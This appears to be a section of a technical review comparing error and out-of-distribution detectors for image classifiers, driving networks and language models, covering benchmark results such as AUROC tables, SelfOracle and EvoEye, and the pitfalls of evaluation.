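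Finally, a single figure for all corruptions can look good even if the detector doesn't work on any of them. Mu and Gilmer's network, for example, classified 98.3% of digits with shot noise correctly, but only 56.3% of shifted digits. Suppose that a detector gives every shifted digit a higher score than every noisy one, but ranks the digits within each group at random. Its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5 on each corruption, but 0.80 on an equal mixture of the two, because most of the errors are shifted digits and most of the correct predictions are noisy ones.

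## Which detectors do best on which kind of input?

No detector does best on every kind of difficult input. In the broadest comparison on small images, softmax scores were best at finding ambiguous images, while most scores that measure unfamiliarity were better at finding adversarial, corrupted and invalid ones. The ranking also depends on the dataset, the classifier, and whether the aim is to find wrong predictions or unusual inputs.

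### Sixteen detectors on four kinds of input

Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained each of four network designs five times and averaged the results. The designs were a small convolutional network, a fully connected network, a DenseNet, and a ResNet-50 with three extra layers. The detectors had to separate difficult images from nominal ones, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

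The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess, the adversarial ones from four attacks, and the corrupted ones from MNIST-C and Fashion-MNIST-C. Fashion-MNIST images served as the invalid inputs for MNIST, and vice versa. The table shows the AUROC of nine detectors, with MNIST first in each cell and Fashion-MNIST second.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
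| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 0.97 / 0.90 | – | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | – | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| LSA | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
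| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The ensembles have no adversarial result because the attacks targeted a single network. The choice of softmax formula hardly mattered, since the other three softmax scores were always within 0.02 of softmax entropy.

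A single average would hide these differences. Over all four kinds of MNIST input, softmax entropy averages 0.83 and MDSA averages 0.78. Without the ambiguous images, softmax entropy averages 0.79 and MDSA averages 0.93.

The AUROC varied little between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.015. The standard deviation exceeded 0.05 for only 29 of 488 results. Weiss and colleagues report that their findings were consistent across the four network designs. However, their tables for each design list identical average AUROCs and differ only in the standard deviations, so readers cannot check this.

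### Why the detectors have different strengths

Softmax scores did well on ambiguous images because the networks had been trained on similar images with split labels. A network trained on many shapes labelled half "1" and half "7" learns to divide its softmax values between those classes. Mutual information did worse because well-trained networks can all give the same split prediction for an ambiguous image. On ambiguous images of garments, the ensemble's mutual information was barely better than chance.

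Dropout's variation ratio had a similar weakness, with an AUROC of 0.79 on ambiguous digits compared with 0.96 for dropout's mean softmax. If every run gives "1" a softmax value of 0.55 and "7" a value of 0.45, the variation ratio is zero because all runs predict "1", although the softmax values show that the network is uncertain.

On corrupted and invalid images, softmax scores did better than chance but usually worse than DSA and MDSA. Weiss and colleagues suggest feature collapse as the reason. DSA and MDSA compare many activations inside the network, so they can detect an unusual pattern even when the softmax values look ordinary. The same applies to adversarial images, where a strong attack can produce confident softmax values but unusual activations.

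LSA was much weaker than MDSA on MNIST, although both estimate how common an input's activations are in the training data. One possible reason is that the usual software for LSA is numerically unstable when it uses many neurons, as Weiss and Tonella warn in their study of test prioritisation.

The autoencoder's score on invalid images fell from 1.00 to 0.49 when the training data were garments, which fits the earlier explanation that a model trained on detailed garments can also reconstruct simple digits. DSA and MDSA also did worse with this training data, but they remained far better than chance.

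On the same task, with classifiers trained on garments, the ensemble's mean softmax was worse at detecting digits than the largest softmax value of a single network (0.64 compared with 0.73). This result is harder to explain, and Weiss and colleagues give no specific reason for it. Using repeated predictions was not a disadvantage in itself, since dropout's mutual information reached 0.86 on these images.

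### Why some scores are far below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.17 means that LSA gave the ambiguous digit a lower score than the nominal one in 83% of pairs. Any threshold that rejects most ambiguous digits would therefore reject even more of the nominal ones.

The main reason LSA, DSA and MDSA did not give the ambiguous test images high scores is that the training data also included ambiguous images, so the test images were familiar.

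Familiarity alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, so something else must have made the ambiguous images look more typical than real ones. This is probably because AmbiGuess's decoders produce images that are smoother and less varied than real handwriting, so the activations for these images lie closer together. Pavlovic and colleagues also found overlap between AmbiGuess's training and test images, which would have the same effect.

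DSA was less affected on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.48, perhaps because it also depends on the distance between classes. Suppose an ambiguous image is 0.5 from its nearest training image, which is 2 from the nearest image of another class. Its DSA is 0.5/2 = 0.25. An ordinary image that is 1 from its nearest training image has the same DSA if that training image is 4 from the nearest image of another class. The ambiguous image is closer to the training data, but its score is just as high because it is near a class boundary.

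Reversing LSA's scores would raise its 0.17 to 0.83 but lower its 0.77 on invalid images to 0.23. Reversal therefore doesn't solve the problem for a developer who doesn't know which kind of difficult input will arrive.

### How the test design affects the ranking

The ambiguous training images helped the softmax scores and hurt the scores that measure unfamiliarity. Most real training sets contain few ambiguous images, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.31 may be smaller in practice. Softmax entropy would probably still separate ambiguous images from ordinary ones. In networks trained only on ordinary digits, it averaged 0.73 on ambiguous digits and 0.10 on ordinary ones. For garments, the figures were 1.05 and 0.33. But Weiss and colleagues did not compare all the detectors on these networks.

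The other three tests favour detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. Digits and garments look very different, the attacks were not designed to evade DSA, MDSA or the autoencoder, and every corrupted image that a detector accepts counts as a miss.

Some detectors might also do better with more tuning, because Weiss and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended by each detector's inventors and ran a few preliminary experiments.

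### Finding mistakes instead of unusual inputs

The ranking of detectors is nearly reversed when the task is to find wrong predictions on corrupted images. In their test-prioritisation study, Weiss and Tonella compared 39 ways of ordering inputs so that likely mistakes come first. They trained 100 networks for each dataset and tested them on ordinary inputs alone and on an equal mixture of ordinary and corrupted inputs.

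They measured the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which for a long list is approximately 1 minus the average relative position of the mistakes. If the mistakes are on average a quarter of the way down the list, the APFD is 75%. Random order gives 50%. The table shows results on the mixed sets, with versions of LSA and MDSA that treat each predicted class separately.

| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
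|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 88.1 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| DeepGini | 87.8 | 72.4 | 68.9 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 90.6 | 73.1 | – |
| DSA | 69.7 | 71.5 | 57.9 |
| MDSA | 68.6 | 64.3 | 53.0 |
| LSA | 65.1 | 64.3 | 47.3 |

A simple calculation shows how much the change of task matters. The accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report imply that their networks classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly, and that about 93% of all mistakes were on corrupted digits. Suppose that a detector ranks every corrupted digit above every ordinary one, but orders the digits within each group at random. Mistakes on corrupted digits are then on average a quarter of the way down the list, and mistakes on ordinary digits three-quarters of the way down:

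APFD = 1 − (0.93 × 0.25 + 0.07 × 0.75) ≈ 0.72

So even a perfect detector of corruption would score only about 72% if it could not distinguish the corrupted digits the network got wrong from those it got right. DSA's score of 70% is close to that.

On Fashion-MNIST, the networks misclassified about 46% of the corrupted garments. Corruption was therefore a better sign of a mistake, and DSA came within a point of DeepGini. The task may not explain the whole reversal, because the two studies also used different networks and only the 16-detector study added ambiguous images to the training data.

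Weiss and Tonella also used the rankings to choose inputs for further training, where an input's unfamiliarity matters more than whether the current prediction is wrong. On this task, DSA and the simple softmax scores did not differ significantly. The gains were small for every method. Dropout did best on the mixed MNIST set, where it improved accuracy by 1.2 points more than choosing inputs at random.

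The surprise scores also took longer to calculate. DeepGini ranked an MNIST test set in about a second, MDSA took a minute, dropout with 200 predictions nearly four minutes, and DSA almost 18 minutes. Neuron coverage, which guides several test generators, often ranked mistakes no better than chance.

The largest softmax value is therefore a strong baseline for finding a classifier's mistakes on blurred or noisy images. Shin and Kim's 2026 results also support this. DSA and MDSA are more useful when a system should stop simply because an input is unfamiliar, such as an image from the wrong kind of medical scanner.

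### Softmax, dropout, ensembles and Flipout

Among uncertainty-based detectors, a deep ensemble did best on average, but its lead depended on one score. In 2022, Weiss and Tonella compared single networks, dropout, ensembles of up to 50 networks, and Flipout, which replaces fixed weights with probability distributions. They used ordinary and corrupted images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset.

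They set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on nominal data, then ranked 15 combinations of method and score by S₁, which combines accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted. The table gives the average ranks of six combinations, where 1 is the best possible.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, largest softmax value | 4.67 | 9.83 | 4.17 | 6.22 |
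| Dropout, mean softmax | 7.17 | 6.17 | 7.42 | 6.92 |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 3.83 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 9.83 | 2.50 | 6.58 | 6.31 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 11.83 | 2.67 | 8.33 | 7.61 |
| Flipout, mean softmax | 11.00 | 12.67 | 13.17 | 12.28 |

No detector was best on every dataset and at every threshold. The ensemble's variation ratio had the best average rank, though its looser thresholds probably helped. With any other score, the ensemble ranked about the same as a single network. The case for ensembles is therefore weaker than Weiss and Tonella suggest when they advise using them whenever enough computing power is available.

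The ensembles had a clear lead on CIFAR-10 partly because they classified images better. Before any rejection, the ensemble was 86% accurate and the single network was 82% accurate. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images were also a weak test of how the detectors handle unfamiliar inputs, because the single network was just as accurate on them as on the ordinary images.

Flipout did worst for a related reason. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 69%, and a weak classifier lowers S₁ even if the detector ranks its mistakes well. Weiss and Tonella replaced ordinary layers with Flipout layers without redesigning the networks, and they warn that the result does not apply to Bayesian networks in general.

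The ImageNet tests used eight pretrained EfficientNet networks, but only with softmax and dropout. The seven scores had average ranks between 3.3 and 5.1, and the largest softmax value ranked nearly as well as the best dropout score. On corrupted images, the largest softmax value raised accuracy from 50% to 75% at the 10% setting but accepted only 54% of the images. Dropout's mean softmax gave almost the same result but needed many more predictions per image.

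Most dropout and ensemble scores needed about 20 predictions, which is more than the five or so networks that earlier work on ensembles had recommended.

### Calibration under increasing corruption

That earlier work measured calibration, meaning whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) examined how accuracy and calibration change as the test data move further from the training data. They found that adjusting a trained network's confidence using held-out data, a common remedy for overconfidence, fell short under such shifts. Some methods that combine several models did surprisingly well, and deep ensembles were the best on most measures.

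Good calibration and good ranking are different properties. Suppose a network is right on seven of ten images, each with a confidence of 0.99, and wrong on the other three, each with a confidence of 0.95. A detector can separate the mistakes perfectly by confidence, so the AUROC is 1. But the calibration is poor, because the average confidence is about 0.98 and the accuracy is only 70%.

An ensemble can improve calibration without improving how it ranks predictions, which helps explain why Ovadia and colleagues' results favour ensembles more clearly than Weiss and Tonella's do. Calibration matters mainly to an operator who needs the probability of an error. It can also matter to one who uses a fixed threshold, because the threshold can fail if corruption changes the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike.

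### The classifier can matter more than the detector

Henriksson and colleagues tested how the classifier affects detection. In the 2019 study that proposed their evaluation measures, they used the largest softmax value to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from Tiny ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.857. The classifier was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. To restore that accuracy on an equal mixture of the two datasets, the detector had to reject 77% of all images.

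An autoencoder trained on simulated motorway scenes in sunshine perfectly separated foggy motorways and city streets from those scenes. This resembles the autoencoder's success with garments after training on digits, since the training scenes were uniform and the new ones looked very different. But the autoencoder and softmax detectors had different tasks, so the results do not show that the autoencoder is better.

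Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, compared the largest softmax value with OpenMax on the two photograph datasets. OpenMax compares a network's outputs with the typical outputs for each class and adds an "unknown" class. They trained two network designs, VGG16 and DenseNet, each in three ways.

OpenMax had the higher AUROC in five of the six cases, but by less than 0.03 each time. Better training made a larger difference. As DenseNet's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 94.6%, the AUROC of the largest softmax value rose from 0.82 to 0.87. For the most accurate DenseNet, the largest softmax value did better than OpenMax. Henriksson and colleagues tuned OpenMax on only one stage of training, so tuning it again at each stage might have improved its results.

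At a very strict threshold, the detectors missed more outliers when the classifier was most accurate. Henriksson and colleagues suggest this happened because the network had become overconfident and because some classes appear in both datasets.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) reports that detectors recognised images of random noise with every classifier except VGG16, where they failed completely. It also reports that OpenMax did no better than the largest softmax value. The best results came from DenseNet-121 with ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before reading the softmax values.

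### Larger datasets and pretrained models

MDSA's success on MNIST does not carry over reliably to colour photographs. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) tested a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, as MDSA does, with a DenseNet-101 classifier. The table compares its false-positive rates at 95% detection (lower is better) with those of the largest softmax value and KNN+, which uses the distance to nearby training images.

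| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 false positives (%) | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.92 | 50 | 0.75 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 | 36 | 0.66 | 75 |
| KNN+ | 0.98 | 12 | 0.90 | 37 |

The Mahalanobis detector had a worse AUROC than softmax but a better false-positive rate. KNN+ did much better than both, so distance from the training data can still be a useful signal on photographs. However, the classification accuracies suggest that KNN+ used a differently trained network, which may explain part of its advantage.

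OpenOOD provides a wider comparison on images of new classes. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. In 2025, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced PLF, a detector that adjusts a network's internal features. The paper reports that PLF was the only method to rank in the top three on all four OpenOOD benchmarks tested. The tuning data included outliers, as OpenOOD's rules allow, so a developer without suitable outliers to tune on may get worse results. All four classifiers were ResNets.

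Recent work also uses larger pretrained models, but differences in tuning make the results hard to compare:

- *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) covers ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. It takes its figures from earlier papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and some are missing.
- *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* uses the same three designs but searches for new settings on each benchmark, because researchers had tuned most of the detectors on natural photographs.
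- *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors and tunes them on a mixture of nominal images and outliers.

The finding that no detector is best in all cases still holds, but the detailed ranking from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has not been confirmed on large pretrained models. OpenOOD mainly tests whether a detector recognises new classes, so a high rank on its leaderboard is not evidence that a detector can find ambiguous or adversarial images. For new classes, the Mahalanobis results already give reason to doubt that the MNIST ranking applies.

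### Combining detectors

Because the detectors have different strengths, Weiss and colleagues recommend using several of them together. They did not test any combination. The simplest rule is to reject an input if either of two detectors rejects it, but this also adds their false alarms. If k detectors each have a false-alarm rate of ε and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

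If detectors reject ordinary inputs independently, two that each reject 5% will together reject 9.75%, and three that each reject 10% will together reject 27.1%. The increase is smaller if the detectors tend to reject the same inputs.

Suppose 10,000 inputs include 50 ambiguous and 50 unfamiliar ones. The invented figures below compare a softmax detector with one based on distance from the training data.

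| System | Ambiguous inputs caught | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, at 5% | 40 | 20 | 495 |
| Distance, at 5% | 2 | 45 | 495 |
| Either, at 5% each | At least 40 | At least 45 | 495 to 990 |
| Either, at 2.5% each | At least 34 | At least 42 | About 250 to 495 |

Using both detectors at 5% each catches at least 25 more difficult inputs than softmax alone but may reject up to 495 more ordinary ones. Halving each detector's rate keeps the total share of ordinary inputs rejected within the original 5% limit. In this example, the combination still catches more difficult inputs than either detector alone, but it catches fewer ambiguous ones than softmax alone. If nearly all the difficult inputs were ambiguous, adding the distance detector would make the system worse.

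A developer can measure the combined false-alarm rate on nominal validation data and adjust both thresholds until the rate is acceptable, without assuming that the detectors' errors are independent.

Another option is to merge the scores into one and use a single threshold. Adding them can fail because an ambiguous image may have a high softmax uncertainty but an unusually low distance score, and the two partly cancel out. Kaur and colleagues' method learns a weight for each score instead. Weiss and Tonella describe a similar system, NIRVANA, which trains a classifier on several uncertainty scores to predict mistakes. Both depend on how well the training examples represent the difficult inputs that arrive later.

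Evidence from larger datasets is mixed. *COOkeD* (2025) combines an ordinary classifier with the image-and-caption model CLIP. The combination outperformed most leading OpenOOD detectors, but SCALE and CombOOD did better on the full ImageNet benchmark. The combination also made the classifier more accurate, by 10% to 20% on the full-spectrum version of that benchmark, which includes images whose appearance has changed. Li, Sha and colleagues found only a small gain from using two scores with separate thresholds.

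## Do the findings hold beyond small image classifiers?

The findings partly hold beyond small image classifiers. In simulated driving, as on small images, deep ensembles did well, no detector was best everywhere, and rankings changed between studies. But a steering network has no softmax values, so researchers had to decide what a detector should measure before they could test one. They also had to decide what counts as a failure, because a single wrong output may do no harm.

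### From a wrong steering angle to a crash

Many driving studies use a network that receives a camera image and outputs a steering angle. This task is called regression because the output is a quantity, not a class. A tester can run the network on images from a human driver's trip and calculate its mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

Here θᵢ is the driver's steering angle for image i, and θ̂ᵢ is the network's. Suppose one network steers 1° too far left on all 20 images from a two-second stretch of road, while another alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right. Both have a mean error of 1°. At 30 miles per hour, the constant error would carry a typical car about 2.3 metres to the left, while the alternating errors would almost cancel out.

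A test on recorded images cannot reveal this drift, because every image shows the road from the human driver's position. In a simulator, the network's output moves the car and so changes the next image. This feedback can also correct the drift, because the network may steer back when the car is off-centre.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline tests on recorded images with online tests in a simulator. They tested three steering networks, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Large errors on recorded images always led to severe safety violations in the simulator. But many violations in the simulator came from small errors that added up, and the offline tests missed them. The researchers also looked for conditions under which offline tests could replace the simulator, but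 found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

### Generating bad weather

DeepTest, a 2018 generator, alters driving photographs with operations such as blur, rotation, and added fog or rain. It reports a failure if the steering angle changes too much. Labels may not be preserved here either, because rotating or shifting a road scene can change the correct angle. DeepRoad, from the same year, uses a GAN to turn sunny scenes into rainy or snowy ones. The results look more natural than an overlay, but the GAN could also redraw the edge of the road. Both tools test individual steering angles and don't check whether the car stays on the road.

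Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2020) changed the weather in a simulator while the car was driving. Rain increased from 100 to 10,000 particles per second and then eased off. They varied snow, fog and daylight in the same way. They counted a failure when the car hit something or left the road. The simulator records both events, so nobody has to decide which steering angle was right.

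### SelfOracle's warnings

SelfOracle, which appeared earlier as a validator, was originally a detector for this driving task. It averages the reconstruction error over recent camera images, so one odd image does not trigger an alarm. Stocco and colleagues trained it on drives in normal conditions and tested it with three steering networks, three tracks and eight sets of conditions. An alarm counted as correct only if it left more than four seconds to react.

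SelfOracle was compared with a reimplementation of DeepRoad's input check, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

| Detector and target false-alarm rate | Failures predicted (%) | False alarms in changed conditions (%) | False alarms in normal conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% | 77 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| SelfOracle, 1% | 56 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepRoad's check, 5% | 33 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
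| DeepRoad's check, 1% | 21 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

The rates are per window of about three seconds, so a false alarm rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm per minute of normal driving. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures. In changed conditions, the looser setting produced 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones.

SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the event. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be because the bad weather built up gradually, so images from well before a failure already looked unusual. SelfOracle may therefore have detected the rain rather than the approaching failure. That would also explain many of the false alarms, since the car could handle light rain.

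### Attention maps and disagreement between networks

A detector that uses only the camera image has little evidence of a failure when the road looks normal but the steering network is faulty. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tries to detect such failures from attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. It adds random noise to 20 copies of an image, calculates a map for each copy and averages the maps. In one of its best versions, the score is the average change from one image's map to the next, and ThirdEye raises an alarm if the highest score in a short window passes a threshold.

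The test contained 349 failures. About a third happened in bad weather. The rest happened in sunshine, with networks in which a program had introduced faults such as wrong training labels. ThirdEye caught 99% of the failures on average, one to three seconds before they happened, compared with 86% for SelfOracle. Only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both tools with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty score for a steering angle is the variance of the repeated predictions. If three networks output 4°, 5° and 6°, the mean is 5° and the variance is 0.67. Outputs of −10°, 5° and 20° have the same mean but a variance of 150.

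This score measures disagreement, so, like mutual information, it can miss ambiguous inputs. If human drivers turned left at a fork half the time and right the other half, training that minimises squared error would push every network towards the average, which is straight ahead, where there is no road. The networks would all agree, and the variance would be close to zero.

The table gives F₃ scores, a version of the F-measure that gives recall R (the share of failures caught) more weight than precision P (the share of alarms that are correct):

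F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

| Detector | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Dropout, 32 predictions | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

SelfOracle beat the small ensemble in severe weather but was by far the weakest on faulty networks, as expected, since it doesn't examine the network. The small ensemble was the fastest, at 2.5 milliseconds per image versus 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles.

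ThirdEye had a higher F₃ than SelfOracle in the 2022 study (85 versus 57) but a lower one in the 2024 study (66 versus 75). Grewal and colleagues used recordings from the ThirdEye study, but they matched the length of each window to the actual frame rate and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold. Because the ranking changes with such details, it is weak evidence that either tool is better.

The ensembles' lead is larger, but there are two reasons for caution. Grewal and colleagues report each detector at the threshold that worked best in the test, which a developer could not know in advance. They also scored images from earlier drives, in which other copies of the network were steering, so the ensembles predicted another network's failures, not their own.

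The third reason is the way false alarms were counted. Both papers say they counted false alarms on sunny laps, but both also describe precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If the count came only from sunny laps, a sensor that raised an alarm whenever it rained would get a perfect score on the rain tests. The original SelfOracle study was stricter because it also counted an alarm as false if it was raised in bad weather that the car handled safely.

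### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

Most driving generators search for failures of the car. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents one called Foresee. It starts with a simulated drive that ended safely and finds the moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian nearly crossed the car's path. It then cuts out a short scene around each near miss and makes small changes, such as replacing another car with a faster model. Foresee exposed 38% more failures than using SelfOracle to choose the moments.

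A collision that the detector already predicts correctly does little to improve the detector. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, published in July, therefore search for drives that the detector, which they call a monitor, judges wrongly. Their monitor reads messages from the parts of a driving system that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. From the last five sets of messages, it estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. The search scores each simulated drive x by the monitor's average error:

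f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is the estimated risk at moment i, and yᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a collision follows within three seconds of only the last two moments, the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.275. A safe drive can score highly if the monitor keeps raising false alarms, even though a search for crashes would discard that drive.

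EvoEye picks an earlier drive at random and looks at the scores of similar drives. If those scores are high or vary widely, it is more likely to try another scenario nearby. Otherwise, it tends to sample from the whole range of scenarios. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the scores.

Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye on Baidu's Apollo driving system in two simulated situations, cars cutting in on a highway and a junction without protected turns. They gave each method of collecting new training data six hours. The table shows the percentage of dangerous moments that the monitor caught when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of safe moments. The last two columns cover only the pre-collision warning periods that the original monitor missed.

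| New training data | Highway | Junction | Highway, missed before | Junction, missed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 64.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random scenarios | 42.6 | 69.5 | 13.5 | 38.8 |
| Search for collisions | 39.9 | 65.8 | 12.9 | 30.2 |
| EvoEye's search | 56.4 | 75.0 | 31.2 | 47.9 |

Searching for the monitor's errors clearly helped more than searching for collisions. The larger gain in the paper's summary, up to 37.8 percentage points, is the monitor's improvement over older detectors before any of this retraining.

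A monitor that learns from its own test generator may fit the generator's scenarios without getting better at predicting collisions in general. Cheng and colleagues partly guard against this by testing on randomly sampled drives that the search did not produce. But those drives use the same two situations and vary only the same speeds, positions and timings, so the results don't show whether the monitor would recognise a danger that these settings cannot produce, such as a child running into the road.

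A monitor that flags only 5% of safe moments is still likely to raise at least one false alarm per drive, because a drive contains hundreds of moments. The highway test had 75 drives, of which 25 ended in a collision. Before retraining, the monitor raised an alarm in all 25, but its precision of 37.3% per drive implies that it also raised false alarms in 42 of the 50 safe drives. Requiring three alarms in a row reduced this only to 39.

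### When there is no prediction to score

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence value. If it misses a pedestrian, there may be no box and so no confidence value to check. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a network that finds road users in laser scans, and counted an error whenever it missed at least one in the area ahead of the car. When they used low confidence to predict these errors, the AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than chance. They suggest that busy scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that the network finds with high confidence.

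TRIM looks at activations inside the network instead. It summarises each group of activations with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small second network examines the summaries from four successive scans. Using four scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of the errors, TRIM still had to flag 76% of the error-free scans. About 15% of the scans contained an error, so only about 18% of its alarms would be correct. The activations contain some information about missed objects, but the alarms are far too unreliable for a car to brake at every one.

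### Language models

A language model's softmax values apply to the next word or part of a word, so they can be low because several wordings are equally good, even when only one answer is likely. One common remedy is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times. If it answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, the entropy is 0.61, however the answers are phrased. If it answers Sydney all ten times, the entropy is 0 and a detector accepts the mistake, as it does when every network in an ensemble makes the same error.

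The kinds of difficult input also have equivalents, although what counts as an error changes.

| Image test | Equivalent for a language model | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted image | The same question with typing errors or different wording | An answer that does not match the original correct answer in meaning |
| Ambiguous image | A question with two reasonable readings | An answer that is wrong under both readings, or one that ignores a difference that matters to the user |
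| Invalid image | A question with no answer or a false premise | Any answer that accepts the premise |

For text questions, rewording replaces the label-preserving changes made to images, and it can just as easily change the correct answer. Adding the seemingly harmless "in Europe" to "Which countries border France?" removes Brazil and Suriname from the answer, since they border French Guiana, which is part of France.

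A language model can respond correctly to an unanswerable question, whereas a digit classifier must assign a digit even to an invalid image. For example, when a user asks who first walked on Mars, the model can reply that nobody has. If it does so ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 and the detector is right to accept the answer. A test that requires the detector to reject every unanswerable question would count this as a miss.

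Testers can still set a detector's threshold on ordinary questions and calculate AUROC, but they need a reliable way to mark free-form answers right or wrong. A second model can judge the answers, as in VLTest, but its mistakes distort the detector's results in the same way as wrong image labels.
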